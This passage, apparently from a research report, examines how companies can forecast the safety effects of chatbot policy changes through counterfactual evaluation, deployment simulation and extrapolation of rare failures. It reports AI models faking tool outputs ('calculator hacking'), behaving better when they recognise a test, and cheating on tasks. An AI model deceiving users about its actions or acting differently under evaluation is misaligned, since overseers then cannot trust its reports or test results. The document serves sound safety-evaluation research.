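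Human decisions add a further difficulty because a judge or reviewer may respond to things that no one wrote down, whereas an automated banner depends only on the score, which the company has recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors gives misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still obtains exact answers only by assuming strict overlap and that the recorded information accounts for who was selected. Without those assumptions, it obtains a range.

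Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would hold, and the outcomes of those released show how a stricter algorithm would have done. A company could likewise compare reviewers who seldom refer cases to the police with those who often do, if it assigns cases at random. But attacks are so rare that even the most lenient reviewer's cases would probably include none.

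### Randomising near the threshold

A company can create overlap by letting chance decide a small share of cases. Bing did this with its reserve, the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear in the most prominent positions. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves on each of 22 million result pages by a random number, which averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Bottou and colleagues then reweighted the pages to estimate what would have happened at other settings. Their estimates closely matched measurements from a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The uncertainty grew sharply outside the range the random numbers had covered. The researchers also deliberately excluded any adaptation by users or advertisers.

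The payments company Stripe adapted ideas from advertising research to fraud, which is closer to safety moderation because the company can't observe whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains the approach with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, Stripe's threshold for blocking. The company lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 in the blocked range, so that range contains about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, a sensitivity of 89%. Stripe can use the same records to test any number of other thresholds or models.

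To avoid losing money on obvious fraud, Stripe made the chance of releasing a payment depend on its score. It released more payments just above the cut-off, where the model was least certain, and very few near 100. This makes the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each one it releases counts as 10,000, and Stripe's measured accuracy jumped as such payments entered and left its 90-day window. Manapat also warns that the randomised events must be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Stripe would have to release or block the whole session. Similarly, a chatbot company would have to randomise by user rather than by message.

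Deaths are rare even among high-scoring users, while fraud is common among high-scoring payments. If the chatbot company took no action on a random 1% of the users who score between 0.8 and 0.9, that would be 41,000 people a week, of whom about 1,000 are at risk.

| Invented example, 1% of the band left alone for a year | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable severe outcomes in that group | 0.5 | 52 |
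| Chance of seeing none | 59% | Almost zero |
| Extra severe outcomes under the full change | 52 a year | 5,200 a year |

If q is high, a year of data would estimate the effect to within about 27%. If q is low, the company will probably see no deaths. It could then use the rule of three to put an upper limit of about 6 extra severe outcomes a week on the effect of the full change, far below the 100 at the top of the original range. These figures assume that the company learns of every death and that the intervention would have prevented all of them. If 1 in 10,000 of the at-risk users died each week despite the intervention, the untreated group would have about five deaths a year anyway, and the company could not detect an average increase of half a death.

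The doubly robust estimator barely helps here, because it removes only the part of the variance that a model can predict. When no one's weekly risk is above 1 in 1,000, even a perfect model would remove less than about 0.1% of the variance, since almost all of it comes from which few people happen to die.

The experiment is most informative when q is high, and in that case it would lead to 52 deaths. Making the change for everyone would lead to a hundred times as many, so a company willing to do that has little reason to refuse a 1% trial first. That is a fair argument against an untested launch, but it doesn't justify withholding help from people the classifier has identified as being in danger when the company could keep the old threshold.

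A milder design would randomise in the other direction. The company could show the helpline banner to a random share of users who score between 0.7 and 0.8 and would normally see nothing. Nobody would lose protection, though false alarms would increase. This would give direct evidence about lowering the threshold, but it would give evidence about raising it only if people just above 0.8 respond to the banner much like those just below. Regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off without randomising anyone, depends on a similar assumption.

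### Worst-case bounds

Where randomising is unacceptable, the company can calculate the best and worst results by assuming first that no one whose treatment changes would come to harm, and then that everyone would. D'Amour shows that, for a comparison with a single existing system, the gap between these bounds is proportional to the share of cases in which the new system would drop the old one's intervention. In the invented example this share is 0.41% of users, so the number of severe outcomes in the band under the new rule is between zero and 4.1 million a week, a range that is correct but too wide to be useful.

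Bottou and colleagues use the same idea to separate two kinds of uncertainty. They drop the cases whose weights are too large to trust and add a worst-case allowance for what they dropped. If most of the final range comes from that allowance, the company needs to try more varied actions, whereas if most of it comes from ordinary sampling error, the company only needs more data. For a fixed threshold and a rare outcome, nearly all of the range comes from the allowance.

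Further assumptions narrow the range. If only users whom reviewers would label as at risk can come to severe harm, the upper bound falls from 4.1 million to about 112,000. Records from two live rules can also help, because one rule may have left alone some of the people the other acted on. *DOLCE* (2025) mentions another option, evaluating a different change that stays within what the old rule sometimes did. This isn't possible for even the smallest increase in a fixed threshold, because the old system never left anyone above 0.80 alone.

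Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, instead assume that outcomes change smoothly, so that similar people have similar risks. In two partly simulated examples, this gave tighter bounds that still contained the right answer. Suppose that among users who score just under 0.8, where the system doesn't intervene, 1 in a million suffers a severe outcome each week. If that rate can rise by at most 10 in a million between 0.8 and 0.9, the band would contain no more than about 20 severe outcomes a week under the new rule. If the rate can rise by up to 20 in a million, the maximum is about 37. We can't tell from the logs how much the rate would rise, because the old system intervened with every user above 0.8.

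## Second view: replay past conversations through the changed system

A company can test how a retrained chatbot would respond in a past conversation by giving it that conversation and having it write the next reply. The company's logs hold past scores, but they don't contain these new replies. For example, after OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2025, it could use this method to see how the updated model would answer someone who had hinted at suicide in an earlier conversation.

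Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. They argue that the company can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from a random sample of real conversations, but not from deliberately hard tests, and that it can check the forecast once the model is live.

### The five steps

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including that message. This part is the prefix. The team discards everything after it.
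2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Estimate.** The team fixes a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the cases. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
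5. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

The rate of bad replies when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic is r(X → Y), and the real rate once X is in use is r(X). The method assumes that these two rates are close. It simulates only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in the team's early experiments.

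### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence because the team finalised them before looking at the real rates, while the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

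The team compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts that had drawn bad replies in the past. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test could not indicate a direction. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

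A company also can't identify the cases with large changes until after the release. In the other 14 cases, the simulation predicted the right direction in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, little better than chance. Before a release, a company can go only by the size of the change it forecasts. In the published figures for the same 27 cases, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× twelve times, and the direction was right in ten of those. The forecast size could still be far off. The simulation forecast that self-harm failures would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but they fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

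OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. However, for GPT-5.4, a much simpler method did about as well: assuming that each kind of failure would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The simulation beat this naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

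That score penalises a forecast for making the observed count improbable. If the forecast rate is p, and graders find K bad replies among N, then

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Common failures dominate the average. The simulation did very well on lies about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the real rate rose from 65 to 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real rate was 322, and these two results nearly cancelled out. The difference between the methods on self-harm carried about 1/700 of the weight of the difference on fabricated facts, so the overall p-value gives almost no information about rare harms, and the results for individual categories are more informative.

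| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right. But in the three categories closest to suicide and mental health, the simulation was less accurate than assuming no change. For self-harm this may be due to chance, since a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain only about 11 such failures at the forecast rate. Chance can't explain the error for emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast.

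It is also not settled whether replay forecasts better than hard prompts. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they were not significantly better than the hard prompts (p = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone looked at the real rates. After the team corrected an error it found later, the new forecasts beat the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat that result as confirmatory because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

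The forecast rate can closely match the rate measured in live traffic even when both are wrong, because the same graders produced them. If the graders miss half of all dangerous replies, they will miss about half in the simulation and half in live traffic, and the two rates will still agree.

### Where the errors came from

Two things can make the simulation differ from real use. The simulated environment may not match the live one, or the conversations may have changed since the team collected the prefixes. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which they could do after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

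r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → X) / r(X)] × [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)]

In the first ratio, the model and the traffic are the same, so any gap comes from the environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, and only the traffic differs. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a web search. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the live product's, and they say they have fixed this.

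That is encouraging, because engineers can repair a test environment but can't collect next month's conversations in advance. But the four models were successive versions of one product, and the researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Tools make a faithful replay harder. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites as they stood at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. It gave this model the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real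 and simulated sessions. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

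### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and ordinary tests are easy to detect. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it correctly labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Real prefixes lack most of these features because real users wrote them.

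The model's own reasoning during the tasks showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 27% of the tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

How much this distorts results depends on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

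Test recognition doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A company therefore can't correct the results of an ordinary test by assuming that the real failure rate is higher, which strengthens the case for realistic replay.

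### What outsiders can do

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The people in it agreed to release their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

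Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors from using public data were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools, which were largely absent from chats of that period. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories only from 3.6× to 4.0×, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

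Outsiders can use the same data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. The researchers aren't sure why. Both methods may be measuring the models' general quality, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about severe failures.

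WildChat is probably a weaker guide to conversations about suicide. People who have agreed to have their chats published are less likely to confide that they are in danger, and about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain only one or two user messages. Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse in Anthropic's longer test scenarios than on single messages, so short chats may miss the failures that matter most. Outside assessors may learn more by working inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organisation Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement for Transluce staff to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site.

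### From new models to new rules

Every forecast in the study was for a new model, so the study gives no direct evidence that the method can predict the effect of changing a threshold. If a threshold only decides who sees a banner, replay is unnecessary because re-scoring already identifies those users. Replay becomes useful when crossing the threshold changes the reply, for instance by adding a cautionary instruction or switching to a more careful model.

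For the method to work here, the company would have to replay the whole system, including the classifier, the threshold and any standing instructions, not just the model. It should also run the old and new rules in the same simulated environment, so that errors common to both at least partly cancel. This matters because many threshold changes will probably shift the rate of bad replies by less than 1.5×, and the simulation did little better than chance on shifts that small.

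As with labelling, the company would do best to sample only from the band the change affects. In the invented example, a random sample of 200,000 users would include only about 20 at-risk people who score between 0.8 and 0.9.

Some of the conversations the company needs may be missing. As with re-scoring, the old rule may have cut some short, so replay suits a stricter rule better than a looser one. The study also left out users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. People in crisis may well prefer Temporary Chats. A replay that ends after one reply also can't show whether the user calls a helpline or stops confiding in the chatbot.

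Bad replies are also only a proxy for deaths. Even if we could forecast bad replies perfectly, we would need a number as uncertain as q to turn that into a forecast of deaths.

OpenAI tested one change to its safety system offline, using constructed scenarios rather than past conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short factual notes about worrying things a user said earlier. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. ChatGPT may then give a more careful answer to a question that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up within one conversation.

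| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If they are relative increases, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. OpenAI also built the test conversations to resemble high-risk situations rather than ordinary use.

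OpenAI looked for side effects. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT overly cautious with someone who is in no danger, and the published results don't show how often that happens.

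Deployment simulation could help answer this. The company would replay a random sample of conversations with and without the summaries and count the replies that became needlessly cautious. But a summary draws on a user's earlier conversations, so the replay would need that history too. Williams and colleagues removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts. A study of summaries would need those links, so it would have to protect privacy some other way.

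### How rare a failure the method can find

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a billion users each sent 20 messages a week, a failure slightly rarer than that could occur almost 100,000 times a week without the simulations measuring it.

The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The team assumed that its audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit therefore can't rule out new types rarer than one in 35,000. It would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that failure was fairly common and was the only new one the team knew of in the period.

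Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to catch a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest that future versions could oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. Oversampling would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if no old conversation prompts the model to use it.

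## Third view: extrapolate to failures too rare to observe

A chatbot with a billion users can fail thousands of times a week in ways that an affordable test or replay would probably miss. Some researchers argue that a company can forecast these failures anyway, because its tests hold more information than a count of bad replies. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a query that drew a safe reply in testing may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerous one. A team that measures these small chances for a few thousand queries can see how steeply the risk rises towards the worst of them and extrapolate to queries worse than any it has tested. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down.

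### Small chances behind safe replies

The small chances are real, at least in open models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five open models. They first took one "greedy" reply per query, for which the model picks the most probable word at every step. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each query and had another model judge which were harmful.

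| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many replies, even a very accurate judge could produce figures like these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the queries. But the judge flagged no replies for 82% of the queries tested on Olmo-3-7B. If it wrongly flags replies about equally often for every model, false alarms could explain apparent failures on at most 18% of queries, far below Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

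Failures also tend to concentrate in a few inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that a small group of inputs in a set of maths problems consistently had disproportionately high failure rates. If dangerous replies follow the same pattern, a forecast depends mainly on how likely the worst queries are to produce one.

### Fitting a line to the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score,

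ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a straight line through the scores can never give a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores:

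log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. Only one query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so replacing log S with −log n and solving gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises as n grows. The matching probability is e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose a company measures p for 5,000 queries. The riskiest has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a bad reply, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. So 1 query in 5,000 is at least as risky as the first, and 1 in 500 is at least as risky as the second. A line through these two points (a real fit would use all ten) has a = −12.63 and b = −39.38. For 5 million queries, log n is 15.42, which gives Q = −1.90 and a predicted probability of about 1 in 780 for the riskiest query.

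| Invented example: number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one draws a bad reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 50,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 500,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in 780 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad reply when each of n queries gets one reply, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). In the example, adding up the chances for the riskiest 1 in 500 queries gives about 0.06 bad replies per 5 million queries. If a billion users each sent 20 messages a week, that would be about 250 bad replies a week, although a test with one reply to each of the 5,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

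### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and compared the forecast with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

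The line had a clearer advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen level of risk. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, whereas the bell curve's was in the thousands. It also underestimated the worst query's risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes only a single pass through the model. Real dangerous replies can take many forms, so measuring their total probability requires sampling whole replies and judging them. In a smaller test that did this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries per subject, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. But that test mainly used queries that produced bad replies often enough to show up in 100 to 500 samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities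 as small as those in the example.

No test extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. The example's step from 5,000 queries to 5 million is already at that limit, and 20 billion weekly messages is 4,000 times more than 5 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this. They also assumed that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution.

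### Clusters that the test set misses

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out when these forecasts go wrong. In the usual case they are too high, which is better for a safety team than too low. This happens partly because the fit treats the scores as exact, when it is the scores that vary by chance. The line is then too shallow, so it reaches 1 in 5 million at too high a score. By the paper's figures, if the true answer in the example were 1 in 780, the average forecast would be about 1 in 200.

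The forecast can be far too low, however, if a rare cluster of very risky queries is missing from the test. If a share ε of all queries belongs to the cluster, the chance that m test queries include none of them while N live queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose 1 query in 50,000 belongs to such a cluster and has a 50% chance of getting a bad reply. A test of 5,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none from the cluster. The next 5 million queries would include about 100 from the cluster and produce about 50 bad replies, compared with the line's forecast of 0.06.

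This objection is hard to answer from within the method. The ten highest scores look the same whether or not a cluster exists elsewhere, so a company can't fix the forecast by correcting for past errors or fitting a different curve. Testing more queries does help. A company that can sample 1,000 replies to each of 5,000 queries could instead sample one reply to each of 5 million, and would then probably find dozens of the cluster's bad replies. Deployment simulation does essentially this, so a company should probably split its budget between sampling many queries once and sampling some queries many times.

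Schwarzer and Niekum propose fixing this by training the model until its failures follow the line more closely. When they tried this on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecasts fell about 60-fold. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell only about 1.4-fold. The training also included other examples of the same rare kind of attack, so a company can use this approach only if it knows what kind of attack it is worried about.

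When Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated from 5,000 real WildChat conversations to 50,000, the forecasts were much too high for the toxicity of messages but somewhat too low for one measure of how improbable the text was. Many scores have a maximum, which a straight-line extrapolation will exceed. A company would therefore have to test the method separately on each kind of failure it wants to forecast.

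### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Before it can fit any line, the company has to measure p for each query. Estimating a chance of 1 in 100,000 by plain sampling takes hundreds of thousands of replies to a single query. Importance sampling reduces this by drawing replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives bad replies often, and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a query as

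risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ)

The k replies xᵢ come from the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the judge labels a reply harmful and 0 otherwise. P and U are the probabilities that the original model and the unsafe version, respectively, would give that exact reply.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a bad reply one time in ten, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are bad. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a bad reply, so together they count as 0.005. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model. If the company instead took 500 samples from the original model, it would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no bad replies.

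The ratio P/U varies greatly from reply to reply, and a few large values can dominate the sum, as happened with Stripe's rarely released payments. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the unsafe version with the original. On their benchmarks, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average only if the unsafe version can produce every bad reply that the original can. If it produces some of them very rarely, the estimate will usually be too low, which is the same cluster problem among replies instead of queries.

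The method also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the chatbot. For one query, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test with one version of each query could easily miss the risky wording. The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst risks among the rest. The forecasts were good, but versions of the same query were probably in both groups. Outsiders can't apply the method to most commercial chatbots because it requires the model's internal weights. So far, it has been applied only to single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

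Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), propose blending a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions and measuring how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They found that the logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grew. Extending that line gives a forecast for the original model. If blends with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original complied 1 time in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the forecast for the original would be 1 in 10,000.

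On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well each method separated requests that the model would eventually comply with from those it refused 100,000 times. The test is therefore good evidence that the method can rank requests by risk, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

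### Reaching the tail in steps

Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. A 1 in 100,000 event can be the last of five stages, each reached by 1 in 10 cases from the previous stage. Estimating five 1 in 10 chances takes far fewer samples than waiting for the final event. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that this method needs roughly 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling at the same target probability.

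The stages are hard to define because knowing that a reply is safe doesn't show how close it came to being dangerous. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* by studying readability, which a formula can grade. Using a tiny model trained on children's stories, they repeatedly cut a reply short, had the model write a new ending, and favoured versions with more extreme scores, then corrected for that preference. According to the paper's conference summary, 8 million generations were enough to reach text that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Some estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly their full size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they are probably right only to an order of magnitude. To study harm this way, a company would need a graded measure of how close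 each reply came to being harmful.

Wang and colleagues use a safety model's internal activity as that measure. They correct for its mistakes by multiplying the estimated rate by precision and dividing by recall. Their estimates of how often attackers get past a model's safeguards were within 2.6% of reference values on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%. The company has to supply the share of users who are attackers, and would have to recheck the correction after changing a rule.

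Other estimates make no assumptions about real users. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long replies, using only the models' public interfaces. They drew their queries from an artificial distribution, and they say the resulting probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the failure occurs in real use.

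### Which error costs more

Judging these methods requires a way to score estimates of tiny probabilities. Squared error is nearly useless for this, because an estimate of zero for a true risk of 1 in 100,000 is off by only 0.00001 and so gets almost no penalty. Some alternatives are too harsh, giving an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, even though samplers often return zero when they find no failures.

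Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when e is zero, and α determines whether underestimates or overestimates are penalized more. When ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large as the penalty for the overestimate. An additional weight keeps the rarest events from having almost no effect on the average.

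In tests on very small models, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were weighted relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's new stepwise method usually did best when the two errors were weighted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do best when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. A company forecasting deaths might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, and for the same reason might accept the upward bias in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. It should decide how much worse an underestimate is before it sees which method supports the change it wants to make.

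### Comparing the tail before and after a change

To forecast the effect of a policy change, the company would draw a random sample of real conversations, estimate p for each under the old and new rules, and fit a line to each set of results. Here p should be the chance that the whole system fails, meaning that the model writes a bad reply and the filter lets it through. If the threshold of a filter on replies rises from 0.8 to 0.9, p goes up for any query whose bad replies score between those values. If the threshold only determines who sees a banner, the replies stay the same, so there is no difference in the tail to measure.

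Suppose that in the invented example, the new rule leaves the tenth-riskiest query in the test at 1 in a million but raises the riskiest from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 63,000, about a 1.6-fold increase. The forecast for the riskiest of 5 million queries then rises about 2.7-fold, from 1 in 780 to about 1 in 290, and the expected number of bad replies rises from about 250 a week to 450.

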